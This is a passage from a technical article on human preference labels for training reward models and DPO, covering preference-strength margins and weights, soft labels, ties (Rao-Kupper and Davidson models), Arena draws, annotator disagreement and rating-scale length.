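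The scaled loss gives one "much better" label the same weight as three "slightly better" labels. If 75% of annotators slightly prefer A and 25% think B is much better, the loss is lowest when A and B get equal scores, even though most people prefer A. Some developers may want this because it accounts for how much people care, but the scores then no longer predict which response most people would choose. The ratio between the weights matters much more than their size, because AdamW, the optimiser that Wang and colleagues used, largely cancels out any change that multiplies every loss by the same number.

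Filtering is a cruder version of the same idea. Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally, which amounts to giving each preference a weight of 0 or 1.

Soft labels are appropriate only if preference strength reflects the share of people who would agree with the preference, so they suit the two "Jabberwocky" poems but not the two biographies that differ only in a birth year.

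### Meta's margins and why it dropped them

Meta's developers tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. The small set was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The large set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Annotators' label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
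|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| **Average** | **62.5** | **63.0** | **62.9** |

The largest gains were on the clearest pairs, which the developers considered the most important for improving the assistant, but the average rose by only half a point. The test set had at most about 14,000 comparisons (1,000 from each weekly batch), so each average has a sampling error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are somewhat more certain than this error suggests, because all three were tested on the same pairs. Even so, the case for using a margin is weak, especially for a large one.

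As the calculation above would suggest, the margins also split the test-set scores into a high group and a low group, more sharply with the large margin. This need not be a problem when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, because only the order of the scores matters. Meta trained its early versions that way. It later added PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the size of each score, and Meta's developers warn that PPO can be sensitive to this kind of shift.

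For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew. One plausible reason is that a reward model can learn the size of a difference from a large dataset without strength labels. If annotators choose the more accurate answer 95% of the time and the shorter one 60% of the time, a reward model trained with the standard loss will learn a large gap for accuracy and a small one for length. Those percentages are hard to estimate from little data, so strength labels should help more when the dataset is small.

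Meta continued to use preference strength as a filter. In one place, its developers say only that they removed pairs with "similar responses", which could mean just the lowest of the four labels. Elsewhere they say that, for both the reward model and DPO, they kept pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded those labeled "slightly better" or "marginally better". They treated the two remaining labels the same.

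### Does a weight work better than a margin?

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same 6,766 training pairs from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They used margins of 1, 2 and 3, which match the top three labels in Meta's large set of margins. The table shows RewardBench scores for models trained from scratch and for models initialized from the one trained on helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the ratings model |
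|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best both times. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is also less sensitive to annotators' mistakes because it gives the least weight to slight preferences, where people make more mistakes.

When trained from scratch, the margin and standard models both scored 91.5 overall, but the margin model scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on mathematics and code. The scaled model beat the standard model because it scored higher on safety and the harder chat questions, though it too scored lower on mathematics and code. A different mix of test questions could therefore have changed the ranking.

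How the researchers chose which models to report adds to the uncertainty. They tried three learning rates for each loss. For each training run, they tested up to four saved versions on RewardBench and reported the one with the highest score. The procedure was the same for every loss, but a 1.2-point lead is less convincing when each score is the best of several attempts.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers used the same three losses in DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by an AI, was 40.4% for the standard version, 41.1% for the margin version and 41.0% for the scaled version, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Scores on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, ranged from 52.6 to 52.9. Differences this small don't support the researchers' claim that the scaled version's results underline the importance of modelling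 preference strength.

### Can "slightly better" mean that 75% of people agree?

Liu and colleagues object to Llama 3's approach because it throws away labels that annotators spent time on and merges two levels into one. They propose instead giving each label a number for the share of the population that would prefer a given response, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a five-level scale. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

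Their theory makes one assumption about annotators. For any pair, the average label must equal the share of the population that prefers A, whichever scale the annotators use. If 80% of people prefer A, several sets of answers would satisfy this:

| Scale | Annotators' answers | Average label | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80% choose A, 20% choose B | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Two options and a tie | 60% choose A, 40% call a tie | 0.8 | 0.06 |
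| Five levels | 20% say A is better, 80% say slightly better | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The labels have the same average on every scale but vary less on the finer ones, so a reward model has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumption, every scale leads to the same expected loss, and any finer scale has a Rademacher complexity no higher than that of a plain choice. Rademacher complexity measures how well a model can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee of accuracy on new data. The result also holds for DPO.

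The answers in the table are odd, however, because one annotator in five prefers B when given two options, but none prefers B even slightly when given five levels. Annotators would answer this way only if they reported what most people think instead of what they think themselves. If they report their own opinions, and those opinions are strong, 80% will say that A is better and 20% that B is better. The average is still 0.8, but the finer scale has not reduced the noise.

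The assumption fails outright if annotators use "slightly better" for small differences that everyone can see. Suppose all annotators say that the biography with the correct date is slightly better. The average label is 0.75, although all of them would choose that biography if they had only two buttons. More generally, if everyone would pick the same side on both scales, then

$$\text{two-option average} - \text{five-level average} = 0.25 \times (a - b)$$

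where a is the share of annotators who slightly prefer A and b is the share who slightly prefer B. The averages match only when a and b are equal, which is unlikely for a pair where one response is a little better.

A label of 0.75 for "slightly better" could still be right if slight preferences are unstable. An annotator who gives that rating might choose the other response a quarter of the time when given only two buttons. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 17 of their 29 slight preferences. That gives 59% if the other 12 all reversed and 79% if they all became ties, counting each tie as half, so 75% is possible. The same calculation for "much better" gives between 74% and 87%, which suggests that a label of 1 is too high. Both ranges are imprecise because there were so few comparisons.

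Khorasani and colleagues found 96% agreement for slight preferences, but the dataset's makers had already filtered out most disagreements, so this result is not evidence against the 75% figure.

Liu and colleagues took labels from a large reward model and treated its predictions as the true population shares. They simulated answers that satisfied the assumption by design, so they did not test whether it holds for people. They then trained two small models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

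| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact shares | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other. On new pairs from the training dataset, each model's scores differed by no more than about half a point. The experiment shows how much models could gain from finer labels if annotators behaved as the theory requires.

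A developer could test this directly by randomly assigning annotators to either two buttons or five labels, giving both groups the same pairs, and checking whether the groups' average labels match for each pair.

The proposed guideline might make the assumption more realistic. Annotators who know that "slightly better" means 75% agreement would probably not use it for a wrong birth year. But they would have to guess other people's preferences. Liu and colleagues defend relying on such guesses by citing Francis Galton's 1907 report that 787 people at a fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, and averaging doesn't remove an error that most annotators make in the same direction.

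### Margins in DPO, and prompts with more noise

In DPO, the score gap is β times the difference between two log-probability ratios. If β is 0.1, a margin of 3 requires a difference of 30. The probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one would then have to be about ten trillion times what it is under the frozen copy. Each log ratio sums the changes over every word, so small changes can add up to a difference this large, and the same margin can be easier to reach with long responses than with short ones.

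Khorasani and colleagues correct for length by dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Their main version also divides the gap, minus the margin, by each prompt's noise level q:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\text{gap} - m}{q}\right)$$

For the comparison with a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the slope is 0.88 when q is 1, 0.37 when q is 2 and 1.96 when q is 0.5. Comparisons from prompts that seem noisy therefore affect training less, while the margin stays the same.

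Estimating q is difficult because one pair of responses isn't enough to distinguish a small difference in quality from a noisy prompt. Khorasani and colleagues worked out which sets of comparisons would be enough, but only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their *HelpSteer3-Preference* training data had such a set. In principle, three responses per prompt with a strength label for each pair could be enough, which is a possible advantage of collecting more than two.

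They instead trained five pilot assistants, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured how far each one's score gaps fell short of the margins on the remaining prompts. They then trained a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. The researchers note that q may reflect the pilot assistants' errors as well as disagreement between annotators.

For each of 800 test prompts, a reward model chose between the answer from an assistant trained with each method and the answer from one trained with plain DPO. A score of 50% means no improvement over plain DPO.

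| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed margins | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| DPO with an offset, an earlier margin method | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SimPO, which corrects for length but uses no strength labels | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margins and prompt noise | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margins, prompt noise and length correction | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The 95% intervals are about ±3.4 points. Of the four results for the two simpler margin methods, only fixed margins with the larger model clearly beat plain DPO. SimPO, which uses no strength labels, did better than both of these margin methods with the larger model.

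The full method did much better, and its answers were no longer than those from plain DPO. Prompt noise seems to have contributed, since the larger model scored only 56.6% with margins and length correction alone. But adding prompt noise without the length correction raised the larger model's score by just one point over fixed margins. Khorasani and colleagues trained each assistant only once, so the intervals don't cover variation between training runs, and no people judged the answers. The full method also needs the extra pilot training.

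### Should developers drop pairs with small differences?

Scaled losses and soft labels keep slight preferences but reduce their influence. Many developers remove such pairs, and there is a specific reason to do so with DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability ratios, so training can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely. In the earlier DPO example, the ratio's logarithm rose to 6 for the chosen response and fell to −4 for the rejected one. If the logarithms had fallen to −4 and −14, the gap and the loss would be the same, but the assistant would have become less likely to write the response that annotators preferred. This is called likelihood displacement, and it seems to happen more often when the two responses are similar.

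In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these pairs are useful with a different loss. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rated the responses, and measured each pair's difference by subtracting one rating from the other. They divided the pairs into three groups by this difference and first trained a separate assistant with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The assistant trained on the largest differences did best, and the one trained on the smallest did worst.

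The MixDPO method starts with DPO on the pairs with larger differences, from largest to smallest. For the 7,387 pairs with a difference below 0.5, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the assistant to imitate the chosen response without using the rejected one. With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO achieved a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO. It also did better on that measure than dropping the small-difference pairs.

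The result depends heavily on the threshold the developer chooses. When the researchers used fine-tuning for all pairs with a difference below 1, the win rate fell to 6.5%. With a threshold of 1.5, it was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. On Arena Hard, even the best version of MixDPO scored 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for plain DPO. MixDPO therefore doesn't improve on DPO in general, though the AlpacaEval result suggests that small-difference pairs can be useful.

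It is also unclear whether the method would work with annotators' strength labels. Imitating the chosen response makes sense if both responses are good, but annotators may also label a response "slightly better" when both are poor. UltraFeedback's ratings could distinguish these cases. Because a comparison can't, a developer who wants to imitate the chosen responses from close comparisons would need to check separately that they are good enough.

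Likelihood displacement is not a reason to drop slight preferences when training a reward model, because a reward model doesn't write responses. OpenAI's researchers found that low-confidence labels were worth keeping for their summarization reward model. Dropping pairs on which annotators strongly disagree may help, though. Wang and colleagues' best model from ordinary training scored 93.7 on RewardBench when they removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement, and 92.7 when they kept them. They also removed pairs whose labels averaged to zero, which is unnecessary with the scaled loss because a strength of 0 already gives a pair no weight.

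### Learning the scale from the labels

Margins, weights and soft labels all require the developer to choose a number for each label. Another option, from statistics, is to estimate the boundaries between labels from the data. Khorasani and colleagues describe a model of this kind, in which an annotator's impression of the difference between two responses varies around the true difference, and the label depends on which boundaries the impression falls between.

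Suppose the boundary between "slightly better" and "better" is at 1, and the one between "better" and "much better" is at 2.5. With a true gap of 1, the model predicts these labels:

| Label | Range of impressions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 2.5 | 18% |
| A better | 1 to 2.5 | 32% |
| A slightly better | 0 to 1 | 23% |
| B better, by any amount | Below 0 | 27% |

The loss for "much better" is −log 0.18, or 1.70, which is exactly the margin loss with a margin of 2.5. The two losses differ for the weaker labels because this model gives "slightly better" an upper boundary as well as a lower one, while the margin loss has only the lower boundary. A gap of 5 would therefore fit "slightly better" badly in this model.

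Learned boundaries could also help with labels from different sources. If one company's annotators say "better" where another's say "slightly better", a developer could estimate separate boundaries for each company. Khorasani and colleagues did not train an assistant this way, so the practical benefit is unknown.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered categories to the reward model's output instead. The model predicts a probability for each possible rating of a response. Suppose it gives the chosen response an equal chance of a 3 or a 4, and the rejected response an equal chance of a 2 or a 3. The chosen response scores higher unless both get a 3, so it has a 75% chance of winning, and the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29.

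In principle, these predictions can show disagreement that a single score would hide. A poem that people either love or hate could have high probabilities at both ends of the scale. But training moves chosen responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom, even when the annotator saw little difference, so a wide spread may not reflect how much people disagree.

This method labels responses in some of its training data as good, normal or bad, and doesn't use preference strength. The labels let the model learn whether both responses in a pair were poor. Adding them raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the model's size. When the average also included RewardBench, three of the four models scored slightly lower with the labels.

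## Should annotators be allowed to call a tie?

Annotators often see no real difference between two responses. A developer can let them call a tie or require them to choose one. Allowing ties lets annotators avoid difficult decisions, but requiring a choice means they sometimes have to guess, and those guesses are recorded in the same way as real preferences.

### Forced choices that average to zero

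For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for differences. The only way to avoid choosing was to answer "Neither response is valid", which was meant for pairs so bad that picking the better response would be pointless.

Even so, 22% of the pairs had an average preference of zero, with annotators divided between the two "slightly better" options. Averaging in effect produced ties that no single annotator could call, and the developers dropped these pairs after paying several people to judge each one.

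Counting zero averages probably misses some ties. Three annotators who guess will produce a winner 25% of the time, so if every zero came from guessing, another 7% of pairs were ties that got a winner by luck and stayed in the training data. But some zeros may come from annotators who had real, slight preferences and disagreed. Annotators who followed the guidelines and picked the shorter response when they saw no other difference would all have agreed, and the reward model would have learned to favour brevity from a pair that was really a tie.

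Wang and colleagues kept the forced choice for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They published the pairs whose ratings averaged zero but did not train on them, and they removed a pair if even one annotator called both responses invalid.

Arena, by contrast, lets visitors vote for either response, call a tie or say that both are bad. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) reports that visitors chose one of the last two options in 35.7% of about 1.8 million votes.

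### Four situations that look like a tie

A label that names no winner can come from very different situations, and a reward model should learn something different from each.

| Situation | What the reward model should learn |
|---|---|
| Both responses are equally good | Their scores are close |
| Both responses are equally bad | Their scores are close and low |
| The annotator can't judge, for example because the prompt needs expert knowledge | Nothing |
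| People hold strong but opposite views | The average scores are close, but few people are indifferent |

The last situation becomes visible only when several people judge the same pair.

Many formats merge some of these. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" for two equally good responses, but a single label, "Both bad / cannot judge", covered wrong answers as well as items they couldn't judge reliably. In *SIPO* (2025), a study of models that generate pictures or video from text, annotators worked in groups of four and could call two outputs indistinguishable. The researchers also recorded a tie when a group's votes were evenly divided, so two votes for each side counted the same as four people seeing no difference.

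### Do people use the middle option to avoid thinking?

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a middle option. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested its effect by giving random halves of a sample different versions of the same question. They report in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) that offering a middle option typically moved 10% to 20% of respondents into it and left the ratio between the two sides about the same. They also asked about an obscure bill in Congress. About 30% of people gave an opinion when the question didn't mention "don't know", compared with about 10% when it did.

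*Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior!?* (Wetzelhütter, 2020) reports five reasons, apart from lack of knowledge, that the psychologist Jon Krosnick and his co-author Fabrigar gave in 1997 for choosing "don't know". They include mixed feelings, a neutral view when the scale has no neutral option, not understanding the question, and "satisficing", which Krosnick uses to mean giving an acceptable answer with little effort. Krosnick and Fabrigar concluded that leaving out "no opinion" options would bring out more real attitudes, which supports NVIDIA's reasoning.

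But that conclusion is about "don't know" options, and the evidence on middle options is more favourable. In *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic analysed an experiment from the 1992 Euro-Barometer survey on attitudes to science and technology. Offering a middle option reduced random error in the answers and did not affect their validity. If people had chosen it to avoid thinking, the answers should have become less informative.

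A middle option can still attract people who should have said "don't know". *Middle alternatives revisited* treats "neither/nor" answers as one way of saying "don't know", and describes a second worry, that some people who choose the middle lean to one side but don't want to make the effort to work out which. A developer can address the first problem with a separate "can't judge" button and the second by asking anyone who calls a tie which way they lean.

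Annotators may have to read two long responses, so a quick tie saves them more work than a quick "neither" saves a telephone survey respondent. A "can't judge" answer is also more useful in annotation than in a survey, because the developer can send the pair to an expert.

### Two models that allow ties

The Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability at all. Statisticians extended it in two ways, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use both. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, annotators call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold:

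$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + \nu\, e^{r(B)}}$$

In the Davidson model of 1970, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r(A)}\, e^{r(B)}}}$$

Swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins, and ties get the rest. The constant ν (nu) sets how common ties are. Equal responses tie half the time if ν is 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and 1 in the Davidson model. (Davidson's own formula has ν where Chen and colleagues write 2ν, so the matching value there is 2.)

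Suppose A scores 2 points above B, which makes it e², or about 7.4, times as strong.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Wins for A per win for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 88% | – | 12% | 7.4 |
| Rao-Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% | 16.5 |
| Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% | 7.4 |

Only the Davidson model keeps the original odds. Its formulas for a win by A and a win by B have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves just the ratio of the two strengths. The Rao-Kupper denominators differ because ν multiplies only the opponent's strength. In this example, adding a tie button turns 39% of each response's votes into ties under Davidson, compared with 19% of A's votes and 64% of B's under Rao-Kupper.

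Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle option leaves the ratio between the sides about the same, which fits Davidson's model better. A developer could check whether this holds for annotators by showing the tie button to a random half of them.

### Dropping ties or splitting them changes the scores

Developers who use the plain Bradley-Terry model can drop the ties or count each one as half a win for both sides. A soft label of 0.5 has the same effect as two half-wins. So does a forced choice, on average, if the annotators who would have called a tie pick at random. If the true gap is 2, the two treatments lead a Bradley-Terry model to estimate these gaps:

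| Treatment | If annotators follow Rao-Kupper | If annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Count ties as half-wins, or force a random choice | 1.61 | 1.00 |

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves the forced-choice result for the Rao-Kupper model. When ν is 3, small gaps shrink by about a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. The order of the responses never changes, so the shrinkage matters mainly for training that uses the size of the scores. Calling it shrinkage assumes that the gap in a model with ties is the true one, but a developer who wants to predict how people choose between two buttons would consider the forced-choice gap of 1.61 correct.

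How ties are handled affects results on real votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes between versions of the same model are more one-sided than the models' overall scores predict. The votes imply a score gap 37% larger than the overall scores do when ties are dropped, 21% larger with the Davidson model, and 19% larger when a tie counts as half a win for each model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also finds that including ties lowers the estimated differences between models, and describes estimates without ties as optimistic.

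### Does training on ties help?

Chen and colleagues built the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into DPO. With Rao-Kupper, the loss for a win is the same as Meta's margin loss with a margin of ln 3, or 1.10. Under both models, the loss for a tie is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is zero. If the gap is 2, a tie label reduces it, and the slope of the loss is 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson, compared with 0.38 for a soft label of 0.5.

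To test this on translation, the researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and the two closest in score as a near-tie. When they added the near-ties to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, the model's translations got worse. Developers do something similar when they force annotators to choose and keep every label.

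Labelling the same pairs as ties and using either tie loss removed the damage. The best quality the models reached was then about the same as with training only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the original model. Results on summaries were similar. No human annotators labelled these near-ties, and ties labelled by humans would include more mistakes.

Liu, Ge and Zhu report a larger benefit. They used two language models to identify ties in Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. One found 847 and the other 3,553, both far smaller shares than among Arena voters. They then trained assistants on mixtures with different shares of ties, using either ordinary DPO with the original forced labels or a Rao-Kupper version. AI judges preferred the Rao-Kupper version more often as the share of ties rose, and most clearly when every pair was a tie.

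That last case is weaker evidence for modelling ties than it seems. Every gap is zero when DPO starts, and the tie loss has no slope at zero, so an assistant trained only on ties should stay as it was. The result suggests that leaving an assistant alone is better than training it on near-random choices, which supports dropping ties as much as modelling them.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues, who proposed soft labels, gave ties a label of 0.5 and varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. A larger reward model again supplied the labels. The table shows the RewardBench scores.

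| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 76.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 44.2 | 49.3 |

The researchers conclude that some ties help. Accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset rose by at most 1 to 2 points, but the RewardBench scores show no clear trend. More strikingly, replacing three quarters of the decisive pairs with ties did very little harm. The ties also made the models much less overconfident. A model trained only on ties can satisfy every label by giving all responses the same score, so it learns nothing useful.

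They object to the Rao-Kupper model because it adds a constant to tune and is hard to extend to finer scales, and because a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. These are reasonable arguments for the simpler label if the developer accepts the smaller gaps that half-wins produce.

### What a draw in Arena means

Leaderboards usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of Arena votes in which 30% to 40% of results were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though the researchers still had to predict draws. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

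The researchers believe that draws depend more on the prompt than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts and found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings seemed to matter little. Even in the 10% of votes with the largest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* seems to contradict this. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, closer models tied more often, with a correlation of −0.575 between the share of ties and the estimated difference between the models.

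Both findings can be true. If equal models tied 35% of the time, the Davidson model would predict ties 32% of the time for two models one point apart, where the better one wins 73% of decisive votes. That is 8% fewer ties, within the range Tang and colleagues found. A difference of 3 percentage points hardly helps predict one vote, but it can show up clearly in averages over hundreds of votes.

Ties on easy prompts are less of a problem for reward models than for leaderboards, because a reward model should give two correct answers to an easy question the same score, even if one came from a model that is much better overall.

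Most analyses ignore the difference between Arena's two kinds of tie. *Certified Corruption Budgets* counts each kind as half a win. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports ties in only 20.4% of 1.37 million comparisons, possibly because it leaves out the "both bad" votes.

A "both bad" vote records that neither response was good, which an ordinary comparison can't show. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) extends the Rao-Kupper model so that "both bad" becomes more likely when both models have low scores. This gives meaning to the absolute level of the scores, whereas Bradley-Terry uses only the differences between them. The extension also lets the tendency to tie vary with the prompt, as Tang and colleagues' results suggest it should.

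However, people's idea of "bad" can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that Arena visitors' standards have risen. Many of the models are fixed versions that people judged over many months, so harsher verdicts on them can't be due to the models getting worse. Visitors may also have asked harder questions, though. A developer who uses "both bad" votes as an anchor would need to check from time to time that the votes still mean the same thing.

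### Split opinion is not indifference

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. MultiPref's tie option let the researchers separate these pairs from those that most annotators called a tie.

Reward models were poor at distinguishing agreed preferences, agreed ties and disagreements. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and 66% when they agreed on a tie. When annotators disagreed, the gap between the two responses' scores was similar to the gap for agreed preferences. A small gap was also no better than guessing at identifying pairs with strong opposite preferences. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the model scored 0.46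 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. AI judges had the same weakness, picking a winner in 74% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 43% of the agreed ties.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number, so the difference between two rewards has a spread as well as an average. A difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one above 1.5 counts as a strong preference. Suppose two pairs of responses both have an average difference of zero. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the first pair and 3 for the second, the model predicts 90% ties for the first but only 13% for the second, with 31% of annotators strongly preferring each response. A model that gives each response a single score would make the same predictions for both pairs.

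This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at finding disputed pairs, and it predicted preferences as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model. The improvement is modest, so a developer could not rely on this model to catch most disputed pairs.

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) tested whether people have a preference when a group splits evenly, in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. Twenty people compared the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens, with no tie option, and split 10–10 or 11–9 on 106 of them. Thirteen of the twenty later reviewed those 106 pairs and explained their choices. They were allowed to change their answers but kept 92.7% of them. Seeing their earlier choices probably made them more consistent, but many gave clear reasons, such as preferring dark or light colour themes.

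If a developer had averaged these choices, the 106 pairs would have looked like ties. A tie button would not have prevented this, because people with a clear preference have no reason to press it. To find such pairs, a developer has to have several annotators label each pair and keep their individual labels.

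## How many points should a scale have, and how should they be labelled?

When annotators rate responses one at a time, the number of points on the scale affects how often two responses tie. Machine learning researchers usually call any graded question, such as a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, a Likert scale. Strictly, a single question of this kind is a Likert item, and a Likert scale is a set of related items whose answers the researcher adds up or averages, as the psychologist Rensis Likert proposed in 1932.

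Adding up several answers cancels out some of their random error. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, five equally good questions about the same quality have a combined reliability of

$$\frac{5 \times 0.5}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.83$$

Adding up the answers to five five-point questions also gives 21 possible totals. The five *HelpSteer* attributes measure different qualities, so they are not a Likert scale in this sense. Annotators usually answer only one question about each quality, so developers have to reduce the error by averaging ratings from several people rather than answers to several questions.

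### What a coarse scale costs

Suppose annotators rate 5% of responses 1, 10% of them 2, 20% of them 3, 40% of them 4 and 25% of them 5. The chance that two independent ratings are the same is

$$0.05^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.40^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.275$$

So 27.5% of pairs would tie, close to the 29% of *HelpSteer2* pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A ten-point scale would halve the 27.5% if annotators split each old category evenly between two new ones, but they may not. Bansal and colleagues' annotators used a seven-point scale, and 41% of their pairs still tied.

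More points help only if annotators can use them consistently. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and an annotator's impression of a response has a typical error (standard deviation) of s. Rounding that impression to the nearest of several equal steps, each of width w, adds more error:

$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{s^2 + \frac{w^2}{12}}$$

The table shows the total error for a consistent and an inconsistent annotator, assuming that responses are spread evenly over the range.

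| Annotator's own error | 2 points | 5 points | 7 points | 10 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 |

The consistent annotator's total error falls by two thirds when the scale goes from 5 points to 100, but the inconsistent annotator's error barely changes. A 100-point scale would break most of the inconsistent annotator's ties, but often in favour of the worse response. If two responses are really 3 points apart, that annotator would put them in the right order only 58% of the time.

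### Where the gains level off

The best-known experiment on the number of points is Preston and Colman's *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000). They asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as how prompt the service was. Everyone answered the same five questions eleven times, once on each scale from 2 to 11 points and once on a scale from 0 to 100, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings.

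The table shows most of the scales. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between ratings from the two sessions, and validity is the correlation with a separate overall rating from 0 to 100. The last two columns show how people rated the scales themselves, out of 100.

| Points | Test-retest reliability | Validity | Easy to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 18 |
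| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 82 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 79 |

Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points and see less justification for the popular five-point scale. But their evidence against five points is weak, because the five-point scale's reliability did not differ significantly from that of any other scale, and none of the differences in validity were significant. The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales, but people had to write in a number instead of circling one, which may partly explain the difference.

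A very short scale is probably worse for annotation than these results suggest, because the validity figures, and probably the reliability figures, are based on totals of five answers. Five yes-or-no answers give six possible totals, whereas an annotator who gives one yes-or-no rating can only sort responses into two groups.

Most other studies find a similar useful range. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, recommend at least four points and report little gain from seven onwards. But *Response Options*, an online overview of this research, lists a 1997 study that favoured 11 points over 7 and a 1971 study that found no difference between scales with 2 to 18 points.

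### Do survey results apply to annotation?

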